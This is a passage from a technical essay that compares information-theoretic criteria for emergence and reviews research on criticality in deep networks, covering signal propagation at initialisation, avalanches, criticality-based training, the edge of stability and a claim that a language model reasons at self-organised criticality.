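The epsilon-machine of $Z$ uses only the pasts of $Z$. Defining causal closure requires a second machine, the upsilon-machine, which sorts the detailed pasts of $X$ by what they predict about the future of $Z$. Its states capture all the distinctions in the underlying system that make a difference to the higher level. $Z$ is **causally closed** if the two machines have the same states, so that an observer who sees only $Z$ can make all of these distinctions.

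$Z$ is **computationally closed** if its epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the epsilon-machine of $X$. Merging states of the machine for $X$ then produces the machine for $Z$, with no need to go back to the data.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The upsilon-machine is the smallest machine that predicts $Z$ as well as the detailed past allows. If $Z$ is informationally closed, its epsilon-machine predicts equally well, and it is the smallest machine that does so from the past of $Z$. The two machines must then make the same distinctions.

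They also prove that these two closures imply computational closure. If two detailed pasts give the same predictions about $X$, they give the same predictions about $Z$, so the upsilon-machine is always a coarse-graining of the detailed epsilon-machine. When $Z$ is causally closed, its epsilon-machine is the same as the upsilon-machine, so it is also a coarse-graining of the detailed epsilon-machine.

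Computational closure does not imply informational closure. One of their counterexamples amounts to a device that tosses a fair coin one step before displaying the result. Its detailed state consists of the displayed result and the next one, which is still hidden, and $Z$ is the display alone. On its own, $Z$ is a series of fair coin tosses, which has a single causal state. Merging all the states of the detailed machine produces that one-state machine, so $Z$ is computationally closed. But anyone who looked inside the device could predict the next display perfectly, so $Z$ falls 1 bit short of informational closure.

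### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of diffusion, has a level that is closed in all three senses. Molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a random molecule is chosen, and it moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If $z$ of the $n$ molecules are in the left-hand chamber, then

$$P(z\to z-1)=\frac{qz}{n},\qquad P(z\to z+1)=\frac{q(n-z)}{n}.$$

With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion arrangements but only 41 values of $z$. If 30 molecules are on the left and $q=1/2$, the count falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, whichever 30 they are. Knowing the position of every molecule would not improve a prediction of the count, so the count is informationally closed, and the two theorems imply the other closures. A simulation of the count alone is exact, and an experimenter who sets the count has as much control over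 its future as anyone could have. If some molecules moved more readily than others, the count would no longer be informationally closed, because its future would also depend on which molecules were on the left.

Rosas and colleagues also state that the energy of an Ising magnet is causally closed, but their proof assumes that rearranging the spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true when every spin interacts equally with every other, but not on the usual grid. On a grid of upward spins, two isolated downward spins have the same energy as a two-by-two block of downward spins. Flipping one of the isolated spins lowers the energy, but no single flip lowers the energy of the block, so how the energy changes next depends on the arrangement of the spins as well as on the current energy.

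Their example closest to machine learning is a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which connections between on–off neurons store a few patterns. Each neuron's next state depends on the others only through the network's overlap with each stored pattern. With 1,000 neurons and five patterns, the five overlaps predict their own next values as well as the states of all 1,000 neurons would. But this follows from a formula that sets the connections directly from the patterns, so it doesn't show that a network trained by gradient descent has a closed level.

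Closure alone is too easy to achieve. A part of a system that is pure noise, unconnected to the rest, is informationally closed because nothing can predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore examine the epsilon-machine of each closed level. Noise has a machine with one state, so it performs no computation, and two levels with the same machine perform the same computation even if they look different. Arranging the machines from finer to coarser shows which computations each level performs.

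This requires the epsilon-machines, which are hard to estimate for large systems. The causal interpretation also assumes that $X$ includes everything relevant. If it doesn't, causal closure is only a statement about prediction. Hoel also objects that closure shows a coarse description is valid without showing that it adds anything to the detailed one.

### Where the criteria disagree

The four-state system and the ten-cell ring separate most of these criteria:

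| Criterion | Merging states 1 to 3 | Parity under rule 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic emergence | No: nothing in the system uses the pattern | No: nothing in the system uses the pattern |
| Predictive efficiency | No: states 1 to 3 are already one causal state | No: efficiency is 1 at both levels |
| Effective information | Yes: rises from 0.81 to 1 bit | No: falls from 10 bits to 1 |
| Hoel's 2025 revision | Yes: rises from 0.41 to 1 | No: the score is 1 at both levels |
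| Synergy | Not defined: the system has no separate parts | Yes: no single cell predicts parity |
| Causal closure | Yes, with the same machine as the detailed process | Yes, with a smaller machine |

Parity fails both of Hoel's tests because, under rule 150 on a ring of ten cells, no two rows lead to the same next row, which leaves no uncertainty to remove. A claim that a system shows emergence "by an information measure" therefore means little unless we know which measure was used, and two such claims may not conflict even if one affirms emergence and the other denies it.

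None of these criteria requires an abrupt change. Most of them compare two descriptions of a system whose rules stay fixed. Intrinsic emergence does happen over time, but a market price could become a useful signal gradually.

The best level of description can nevertheless change suddenly while the system changes smoothly. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 each stay put with probability $s$ and otherwise move to one of the other two with equal probability. The original example has $s=1/3$. As $s$ rises, the system becomes more predictable, and the effective information of the four-state description rises smoothly from 0.81 to 2 bits. The two-state description stays at 1 bit and scores highest until $s$ reaches about 0.60. A three-state description then scores highest until about 0.65, after which the four-state description does. A researcher who reported only the best number of states would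 see two jumps, although every transition probability and every score had changed smoothly. Studies of grokking, the delayed and abrupt generalisation of some networks during training, therefore need to track effective information itself throughout training.

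## How signals survive or die in deep networks

The variance of a network's random starting weights determines how signals change as they pass through it, and at one value of the variance the network is at a critical point. This is the best-understood critical point in machine learning, and the value can be calculated with the mean-field theory that physicists use for magnets.

The simplest network only multiplies signals by random weights. Suppose each layer has $N$ units and each weight has mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Every unit in the next layer adds up $N$ random terms, so each layer multiplies the signal's variance by $\sigma_w^2$ on average. This preserves the variance only if $\sigma_w^2=1$. After 100 layers, the variance shrinks to $0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$ times its original value if $\sigma_w^2=0.9$, and grows to about 13,800 times its original value if $\sigma_w^2=1.1$.

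### The variance map

Real networks also have the non-linear function $\phi$ and the added constants, called biases, which start as random numbers with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how signals change in this case. If $z_j^l$ is the total input to unit $j$ in layer $l$, then

$$z_i^{l+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^l) + b_i .$$

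The weights are independent and average zero, so the cross terms disappear from the mean square of this sum. What remains is $\sigma_w^2$ times the average of $\phi(z_j^l)^2$, plus $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide layer, each $z_j^l$ is itself a sum of many small random terms, so it follows a normal distribution with some variance $q^l$. This gives a map from one layer to the next:

$$q^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\int Dz\;\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^l}\,z\right)^2 + \sigma_b^2 ,$$

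where $\int Dz$ means averaging over a standard normal variable $z$. One number, $q$, now describes a layer of any width.

A common choice for $\phi$ is $\tanh$, an S-shaped function that barely changes small numbers and levels off at $\pm1$. Without biases, signals shrink towards zero if $\sigma_w^2$ is below 1. If $\sigma_w^2$ is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink, so $q$ settles at a value $q^*$ in between. With biases, $q$ always settles at a non-zero value, because every layer adds $\sigma_b^2$. Poole and colleagues found that $q$ often settles within four layers.

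### Two inputs

A signal of a steady size is useless if it is the same for every input. Suppose that two inputs produce nearly equal signals, which differ by a small amount $u_j$ at unit $j$. In the next layer, they differ by $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)\,u_j$ at unit $i$. By the same reasoning as before, each layer multiplies the mean square of the difference by

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\int Dz\;\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2 .$$

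When $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, where differences shrink and, after enough layers, every input produces the same signal. When $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is in its chaotic phase, where small differences grow. The edge of chaos is the line $\chi_1=1$. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures the growth of the difference itself rather than its square, is $\tfrac12\ln\chi_1$ per layer.

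Large weights amplify the difference between two signals but don't preserve information about it. The difference stops growing when the signals reach a certain correlation, which is the same for every pair of inputs. Two photographs of one cat therefore end up as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry.

Biases counteract the effect of large weights by adding the same numbers to both signals, which makes them more alike. Large signals also push units onto the flat parts of $\tanh$, where $\phi'$ is small. The critical weight variance is therefore above 1 with biases. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) puts the transition at $\sigma_w\approx1.396$ for $\sigma_b=0.3$, which is a weight variance of 1.95.

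### How deep a network can be trained

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this theory into a limit on depth. As two signals approach their final correlation, the remaining deviation falls as $e^{-l/\xi_c}$. They call $\xi_c$ a depth scale; it is the counterpart of the magnet's correlation length. In the ordered phase,

$$\xi_c = -\frac{1}{\ln\chi_1}.$$

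Training also requires information to travel backwards, because the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that each layer multiplies the squared gradient by $\chi_1$ too, if the weights in the backward pass are treated as independent of those in the forward pass. With $\chi_1=0.9$, the squared gradient at the first of 100 layers is about 38,000 times smaller than at the last, so gradient descent hardly changes the early layers. With $\chi_1=1.1$, it is about 13,800 times larger, and the early layers change wildly.

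They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked when the depth was less than about $6\xi_c$.

| $\chi_1$ | Correlation depth $\xi_c$ | Trainable depth, about $6\xi_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 layers | 9 layers |
| 0.9 | 9.5 layers | 57 layers |
| 0.99 | 99.5 layers | 597 layers |
| 0.999 | 999.5 layers | 5,997 layers |

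The same rule held for both data sets and two training algorithms, although Schoenholz and colleagues could not explain the factor of six. The rule concerns only whether a network can fit its training examples. Their networks classified all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 55% of new ones.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, removes the critical point. Two copies of the same input lose different units, so they drift apart and can't stay perfectly correlated. Switching off just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

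### At the edge of chaos

Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 minus the correlation between two signals. At $\chi_1=1$, the term that would make $\varepsilon$ shrink or grow exponentially disappears, and the next term takes over:

$$\varepsilon_{l+1} \approx \varepsilon_l - \kappa\,\varepsilon_l^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_l \approx \frac{1}{\kappa l}.$$

Doubling the depth now only halves the difference. The constant $\kappa$ depends on $\phi$ and on the size of the signals.

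Tamai and colleagues identify this as an absorbing-state transition, the kind that Dickman and colleagues found to underlie the sandpile. Once two signals are identical in one layer, they stay identical in all later layers, just as a pile with no active sites stays inactive. The order parameter is $\varepsilon$, and fully connected networks have mean-field exponents. In convolutional networks, where units take input only from nearby positions, simulations suggest that the transition belongs to directed percolation, a universality class for activity that spreads locally and can die out.

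Even at the edge of chaos, differences between signals usually disappear eventually, since $1/(\kappa l)$ goes to zero. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that there is only one point where they survive to any depth in a form a computer can use. For $\tanh$, this point is $\sigma_w=1$ with no biases. There, the variance map is approximately $q^{l+1}=q^l-2(q^l)^2$, so $q^l$ falls as $1/(2l)$ and is about 0.005 after 100 layers. The covariance between two signals falls at the same rate, so their correlation settles at a value that still depends on the inputs. The correlation keeps this dependence because $\tanh$ is almost linear for small signals and hardly distorts them.

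These results hold for infinitely wide layers. In a real network, random errors grow in proportion to the ratio of depth to width. Combette and colleagues find that orthogonal starting weights, which scale the length of every signal by the same factor, remove the largest part of these errors.

### Residual connections and normalisation

Most modern networks don't depend on such careful tuning. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can pass through even if the layer does little. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that in $\tanh$ networks with residual connections, correlations approach their final value as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

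Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the signals in each layer to a fixed variance. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, calculated the combined effect of the two techniques. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the residual connection, and let $a$ be the factor by which a normalised layer without one multiplies the squared gradient. The correlation length is then

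$$\xi = \frac{1}{\left|\ln\left[(1-\mu^2)\,a+\mu^2\right]\right|}.$$

With $a=0.9$, the correlation length is 9.5 layers when $\mu=0$ and 52 layers when $\mu=0.9$. At $\mu=1$, the usual strength, the bracket equals 1 for any $a$, so the correlation length is infinite for any starting weights. Doshi and colleagues call such a network critical everywhere, but they caution that a network that trains easily may still perform poorly on new data.

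Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found that the signals at different positions in a text become alike much deeper in a transformer if LayerNorm comes before each attention and feedforward layer than if it comes after.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) compares transformers that use LayerNorm with ones that replace it with a function like $\tanh$, as some have recently proposed. In both designs, each block of layers adds a roughly constant amount to the signal's variance, so the variance after $b$ blocks is roughly proportional to $b$. With LayerNorm, block $b$ multiplies the squared gradient by about $1+\zeta/b$, and the product of these factors grows as $b^\zeta$. For the default starting weights of a standard image-processing transformer, Alekseev's formula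 gives $\zeta\approx2/3$, so a network ten times deeper amplifies squared gradients only about 4.6 times more. With the $\tanh$-like function, the amount by which each factor exceeds 1 shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt b$, so the product grows exponentially in $\sqrt b$.

Alekseev's training results are consistent with this. Transformers with a $\tanh$-like function learned more slowly at greater depths and failed to learn beyond a certain depth, whereas those with LayerNorm learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. Alekseev ran each setting only once, but the failures were large.

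### Avalanches across layers

In an infinitely wide network the signal's size follows the variance map exactly, but in a layer of $N$ units it fluctuates. Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, treat these fluctuations as avalanches, with layers taking the place of time. They feed in a random input of fixed strength $\sqrt{q_0}$ and follow the signal strength $\sqrt{q_l}$ from layer to layer. The avalanche ends when the strength first drops below that of the input. Its duration $D$ is the number of layers before this happens, and its size is the total excess strength:

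$$S = \sqrt N\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left(\sqrt{q_l}-\sqrt{q_0}\right).$$

One study simulated untrained $\tanh$ networks with 3,000 layers, no biases and widths from 25 to 1,000. The weights were redrawn after every 5,000 inputs until about four million avalanches had been recorded. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three powers of ten, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration.

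The results also passed the crackling-noise check, which compares these exponents with how fast avalanche size grows with duration. At width 1,000, the check predicts that size grows with duration $D$ as $D^{1.59}$. A direct fit gave an exponent of 1.53, and matching the average shapes of short and long avalanches gave $1.58\pm0.11$. Ghavasieh and colleagues place the networks in the same universality class as Barkhausen noise, the crackle of a magnet in a changing magnetic field, whose measured exponents are about 1.33 and 1.50.

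However, the exponents are also close to those of the coin-tossing example, 4/3 and 3/2, where there is no phase transition. Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up to an earlier version of the avalanche paper, explains why. For small signals, $\tanh z$ is close to $z$, so

$$q_{l+1} \approx \sigma_w^2\,q_l\times\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i^2 ,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The average of their squares is close to 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$. The logarithm of $q$ therefore takes a random step at each layer, with a mean of about $\ln\sigma_w^2-1/N$. An avalanche is an excursion of this random walk above its starting point, like a run of tosses in which heads stay ahead of tails.

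The walk has no drift when $\sigma_w^2$ is about $1+1/N$. Ghavasieh and colleagues had found nearly the same values by trial, choosing the weight variance that made the distributions straightest on a log-log plot. Their values exceeded 1 by 0.03 at width 25 and by 0.001 at width 1,000, while the formula gives 0.04 and 0.001. The power laws show that the weight variance is close to its critical value. But a random walk in a single quantity can explain them, so they are not evidence of the cooperation between distant parts that gives a magnet its exponents.

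### Other activation functions and ResNets

Ghavasieh also argues that the choice of $\phi$ determines the universality class. If $\phi(x)^2$ contains a term proportional to $x$ near zero, the fluctuations in $q$ grow as $\sqrt q$, as they do in a branching process, and the exponents should be 3/2 and 2. Simulations with two specially constructed functions at width 1,000 gave the predicted exponents for each class. However, the function for the branching class has a square of $10^{-20}+0.001x+x^2$ near zero, which is negative when $x$ is slightly below zero, so no real-valued function can satisfy it. That simulation therefore tests the equation for $q$ rather than a network that someone could build.

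Ghavasieh and colleagues also looked for avalanches in three ResNets, which are convolutional image-recognition networks with residual connections. Signal strength in a ResNet varies greatly between operations, so they gave each layer its own threshold, based on the mean and standard deviation of its signal strength. Avalanche size grew roughly as $D^2$, as in mean-field directed percolation and critical branching processes, instead of $D^{1.53}$. They acknowledge that the power laws were weaker than in the $\tanh$ networks. The ResNets differ in design as well as size, so comparing them isn't a proper test of finite-size scaling. Some of the difference in exponents may also come from the new definition of an avalanche.

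### Susceptibility and learning

The edge of chaos exists at every bias variance considered here, but Ghavasieh and colleagues found that very deep networks on it train poorly unless the biases are tiny. They propose susceptibility as a better guide, defined as the rate at which the steady signal strength $\sqrt{q^*}$ changes with $\sigma_w^2$. Without biases, $q^*\approx\tfrac12(1-1/\sigma_w^2)$ just above the critical point $\sigma_w^2=1$, where the susceptibility is infinite. Raising $\sigma_w^2$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the strength from 0 to 0.070, while the next 0.01 adds only 0.029.

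Biases smooth the transition, as an external field does in a magnet. The susceptibility then has a finite peak, which moves to larger $\sigma_w^2$ and shrinks as the biases grow. The line of peaks meets the edge of chaos only at $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, the same point that Combette and colleagues single out.

To test this idea, Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks with 300 layers of 300 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest weight variance at which training worked tracked the position of the susceptibility peak, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Both quantities rise with the biases, so a high correlation is not surprising. A harder test is whether the height of the peak is related to the width of the trainable range. The correlation between the logarithm of the height and that width was 0.83 for MNIST and 0.58 for CIFAR-10. All these results are based on accuracy on the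 training images.

The MNIST networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues did not train at any weight variance when the bias variance was 0.006. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments of Schoenholz and colleagues, who used a larger bias variance of 0.05 and still found that trainable depth followed $6\xi_c$. The training procedure may explain some of the disagreement. Schoenholz and colleagues searched for good learning rates and trained some networks for 14,000 steps, whereas Ghavasieh and colleagues used one learning rate and 2,000 steps.

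Either susceptibility or correlation could explain why networks with larger biases train poorly. When there are biases, differences between inputs fall as $1/(\kappa l)$ along the edge of chaos, and for small biases $\kappa$ increases with the bias variance. The older correlation theory therefore also predicts that very deep networks should do best with almost no bias. An experiment that varied susceptibility while keeping $\kappa$ fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

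### Who does the tuning

Criticality in an untrained network is tuned rather than self-organised. A signal passing through the network does not change the weights, whereas a sandpile's avalanches change the density that controls them. Ghavasieh and colleagues had to set the weight variance separately for each width, much as someone has to hold iron at 770 °C to keep it critical. The best variance also depended on the input strength, rising from about 1.005 at a strength of 0.1 to 1.05 at 1.7.

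Networks with LayerNorm and full-strength residual connections need no such adjustment, because their starting variance no longer affects the correlation length. But this results from the architecture their designers chose, so the networks don't tune themselves. Training changes the weights and could in principle supply the feedback that self-tuning needs. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect it to keep a network near the critical point, because each task introduces its own characteristic scales.

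## Whether training drives networks to a critical state

A neural network would tune itself to its critical point, as a sandpile does, if the weight changes made in training pushed it towards that point from either side without anyone choosing the right settings. Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021) claimed in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks* that learning generally draws networks into a self-organised critical state. More recent experiments can be used to check whether gradient descent provides such feedback and whether the resulting state shows the scaling that defines self-organised criticality.

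### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 trained networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet data set. They compared each network's output with its input in two ways. The branching parameter $\sigma$ is the average size of the output numbers divided by that of the input numbers, so it is 1 if activity neither grows nor shrinks overall. The Lyapunov exponent is

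$$\lambda_0 = \frac{\ln\Lambda_0}{m},$$

where $\Lambda_0$ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change in its input, and $m$ is the number of modules, roughly its depth. Vock and Meisel take $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda_0=0$ as the critical point.

Newer networks tended to be more accurate (the rank correlation with year was 0.72) and to have lower exponents ($-0.46$). More accurate networks also tended to be closer to the critical point. In regressions that gave each of 21 groups of architectures its own baseline, the two measures of dynamics explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for two measures of size, the numbers of weights and modules. Yet all 80 networks had positive exponents, which Vock and Meisel class as supercritical.

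Better training methods and designs could have improved accuracy and lowered the exponent independently. If the year of publication were the only link between the two, their correlation would be about $0.72\times(-0.46)=-0.33$, enough to explain roughly a tenth of the variation. Year alone therefore probably can't account for the result, but it is only a rough proxy for a decade of engineering improvements, and the regressions did not include it. Architecture also matters a great deal. With baselines for the 21 groups included, every regression explained more than 87% of the variation, even those whose only other predictor was size.

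The measures are also a problem because a network can move towards or away from this critical point without any change in accuracy. For example, halving all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer halves its output scores, $\sigma$ and $\Lambda_0$. The same class still has the highest score, so the classifier makes the same decisions.

Depth also affects the exponent. A wide, untrained network that only multiplies by random weights still stretches some inputs more than the average, even when the variance of the weights is exactly at the critical value. Random-matrix theory gives a $\Lambda_0$ of about 5.3 after ten layers and 16.5 after 100, so $\lambda_0$ falls from 0.17 to 0.03. A positive exponent therefore doesn't prove that a network is chaotic, and deeper networks can appear closer to critical when they are not. Vock and Meisel found that $\Lambda_0$ alone also correlated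 with accuracy, however, so depth is not the whole explanation.

A comparison of two sets of trained weights for the same network designs controlled for architecture more directly. An updated training procedure raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and most networks moved closer to the critical point. Architecture can't have caused these changes, but the new procedure could have affected accuracy and dynamics separately.

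Even if closeness to the critical point did improve accuracy, the historical trend would be the result of tuning by engineers, not self-organisation. Engineers tried many designs and training procedures and kept the ones that worked.

### Adding criticality to the loss

Vock and Meisel then changed the exponent deliberately, which is a better test of cause and effect. They added a penalty to the usual loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

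$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha(\lambda_t-\lambda_0)^2,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the target exponent and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. They trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, using four common ways of setting the starting weights. Ordinary training always left the exponent positive. With a target of zero, the exponent stayed near zero and accuracy on new digits rose in all four cases. They also tried targets of $-0.2$ and 0.2. Accuracy was highest with an exponent near zero and a moderate penalty, and the benefit faded when the penalty was too strong.

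The experiment shows that controlling the exponent can help, but the benefit may not come from a phase transition. This network has only three layers of weights, too few for signals to die out or explode over a long distance. An exponent of zero means no tiny change to an image produces a larger change in the output. Limiting a network's sensitivity in this way could help it generalise even without a critical point.

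The penalty also helped networks that had to learn 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With ordinary training, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks as the exponent rose. The penalty prevented this about as well as an existing method that resets little-used units.

Vock and Meisel saw a more abrupt change when they trained an image-generating network for 40 generations, each on images produced by the one before. The images got worse as the exponent fell towards zero. At about generation 25, the exponent turned negative and the outputs became almost identical. By the end, a classifier trained on the network's reconstructions of digits was 10% accurate, no better than chance, compared with 94.7% with the penalty.

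Vock and Meisel interpret the collapse as a transition to the subcritical phase. But the exponent has to be negative if outputs hardly depend on inputs, so it partly measures the collapse itself. And before the collapse, the images got worse as the exponent approached its supposedly ideal value.

### A local rule that competes with learning

Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, looked for a mechanism that does not require calculating the exponent. They define a unit's activity as how much its output varies between images, and set a threshold equal to the average activity of the input pixels. Their rule slightly weakens some of a unit's incoming connections, chosen at random, if its activity is above the threshold, and strengthens them if it is below.

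They tested the rule without any other learning in networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units. The starting weights ranged from a quarter of a standard size, at which activity vanished within a few layers, to twice that size, at which it grew from layer to layer. After 20 passes through the digit images, all the networks had $\sigma$ close to 1, $\lambda_0$ close to zero and the same average weight.

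This is real self-tuning, because the rule corrects deviations in both directions. The result for $\sigma$ follows almost directly from the threshold, which sets the input's activity as the target for every unit. The approach of $\lambda_0$ to zero is less obvious and more interesting. The rule is not entirely local, since it uses the activity of the input layer to adjust units in every layer. But a thermostat also corrects deviations in both directions, and Vock and Meisel do not report the avalanches or scaling that would distinguish a self-organised critical state from a well-regulated one.

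They then alternated the rule with gradient descent. Gradient descent alone steadily raised the exponent above zero. A stronger rule kept the exponent closer to zero but reduced accuracy, and the network trained without the rule was the most accurate. The two kinds of update tended to move the weights in partly opposite directions, and this conflict increased with the strength of the rule.

The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible. In both, ordinary gradient descent leaves networks with a positive exponent, and neither paper gives any reason to think that it finds the critical point by itself. The 2025 penalty is part of the loss, so each training step accounts for both the exponent and digit recognition, and training can find weights that suit both. The local rule doesn't take into account which connections help to recognise digits, so it can undo what the network has just learned through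 gradient descent. Vock and Meisel offer essentially this explanation, and suggest adding a performance signal to the rule. The networks also differ in depth, so a fair comparison would require testing both methods in the same network.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent does, however, keep itself near a different threshold. It concerns how a disturbance changes from one training step to the next, whereas the edge of chaos concerns how it changes from one layer to the next. Take a loss with a single weight $x$ and constant curvature $c$, so that $L=\tfrac12cx^2$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one step changes $x$ to

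$$x-\eta cx = (1-\eta c)x.$$

If $c$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. For $\eta=0.01$, the threshold is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is $-0.9$, and 50 steps shrink the error to about half a per cent of its starting value. At 210, the factor is $-1.1$, and 50 steps multiply it by about 117.

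A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and its largest curvature is called its sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness while training on all the examples at every step. It tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$. In one network with $\eta=0.01$, and so $2/\eta=200$, the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training should have diverged at that point, according to the calculation above. Instead the sharpness hovered around 200 or just above, and the loss kept falling overall, with many small rises.

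Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. Evidently, one process was pushing sharpness up and another was keeping it from going much beyond $2/\eta$.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain what stops it. When the weights are a distance $x$ from the bottom of the valley along the sharpest direction, the loss is higher by about $\tfrac12Sx^2$, where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by adjusting other weights so that $S$ falls. The larger the swings, the stronger this effect becomes. If $y=S-2/\eta$ is the excess sharpness, then approximately

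$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary learning raises sharpness, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the swings lower it. While $x$ is small, sharpness rises. Once $y$ is positive, the swings grow at every step. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below $2/\eta$, the swings shrink and the cycle can begin again. Damian and colleagues show that these equations are closely related to a standard model of predators and prey, in which two populations rise and fall in turn.

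The same threshold matters for language models. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, compensated for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at various learning rates. The simulation often became unstable at a learning rate very close to the one the real run was using.

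Training commonly reaches the threshold under normal settings, but not under all settings. Cai and colleagues found that it stayed below the threshold when the batches of examples were small, and that it could drop below permanently after a large cut in the learning rate. At one very high learning rate, training continued at about ten times the estimated threshold, but the final loss was worse.

### Why a stability threshold is not a critical point

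At the edge of stability, as in a sandpile, a slow process pushes the system towards a threshold and a faster one pushes it back. A critical point, however, also involves correlations that extend across many parts. The stability threshold does not require such correlations, since it exists at $2/\eta$ even for a loss with one weight. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) proves that both the rise in sharpness and its self-correction occur in a model with very few parameters.

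Damian and colleagues' equations also give the fluctuations at the edge of stability a typical size of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, whereas avalanches in a critical system have no typical size below the limit set by the system. The fluctuations are in this way more like the regular slides of real sand in a drum. The analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable, so it doesn't rule out more complicated behaviour when many directions become unstable together. Showing that such behaviour is critical would require measuring how the fluctuations scale with the size of the network.

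A phase transition should become clearer as a system grows, but the evidence so far shows the opposite for the rise in sharpness during training. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, and under one way of scaling the weights, theory predicts that it does not rise at all in the limit of infinite width.

### A language model said to reason at criticality

In *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*, Gokden (2026) makes the much bolder proposal that a type of language model Gokden designed can reason when certain arrays of numbers inside it reach a steady state at a critical point. The network computes these arrays from the text. Attention in an ordinary transformer compares positions in a text directly, whereas in this model each comparison also passes through one of the arrays. Gokden treats batches of text as the equivalent of grains of sand.

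Gokden trained ten models, each with 110 million weights, using different combinations of peak learning rate and warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its peak). To compare the models, Gokden had each one continue 100 film reviews in separate runs. The proposed order parameter is the difference between the internal arrays in two runs, divided by the magnitude of their average. It is close to zero if the arrays hardly depend on the text. The table covers the nine models trained on about 8 billion tokens and includes their average scores on eight standard tests.

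| Gokden's label | Peak learning rate | Warm-up steps | Order parameter | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-critical | 0.0012 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 39.16 |
| Near-critical | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 0.000013 | 39.35 |
| Near-critical | 0.0009 | 2,000 | 0.00051 | 39.14 |
| Near-critical | 0.0008 | 4,000 | 0.0000092 | 39.33 |
| Sub-critical | 0.0006 | 6,000 | 16 | 36.08 |
| Sub-critical | 0.0003 | 2,000 | 47 | 35.77 |
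| Near-critical, with a loss spike | 0.0010 | 2,000 | 184 | 37.77 |
| Sub-critical, with a loss spike | 0.0008 | 2,000 | 44 | 36.44 |
| Sub-critical, with a loss spike | 0.0006 | 2,000 | 18 | 36.81 |

The order parameter clearly separates the first four models from the rest. A tenth model, trained on five times as much text, had the lowest order parameter and the highest score, 40.21. But within each group, the order parameter predicts a model's quality poorly. The first four models' scores differ by only 0.21 points, although their order parameters differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Among the other five, the model with the largest order parameter has the best score.

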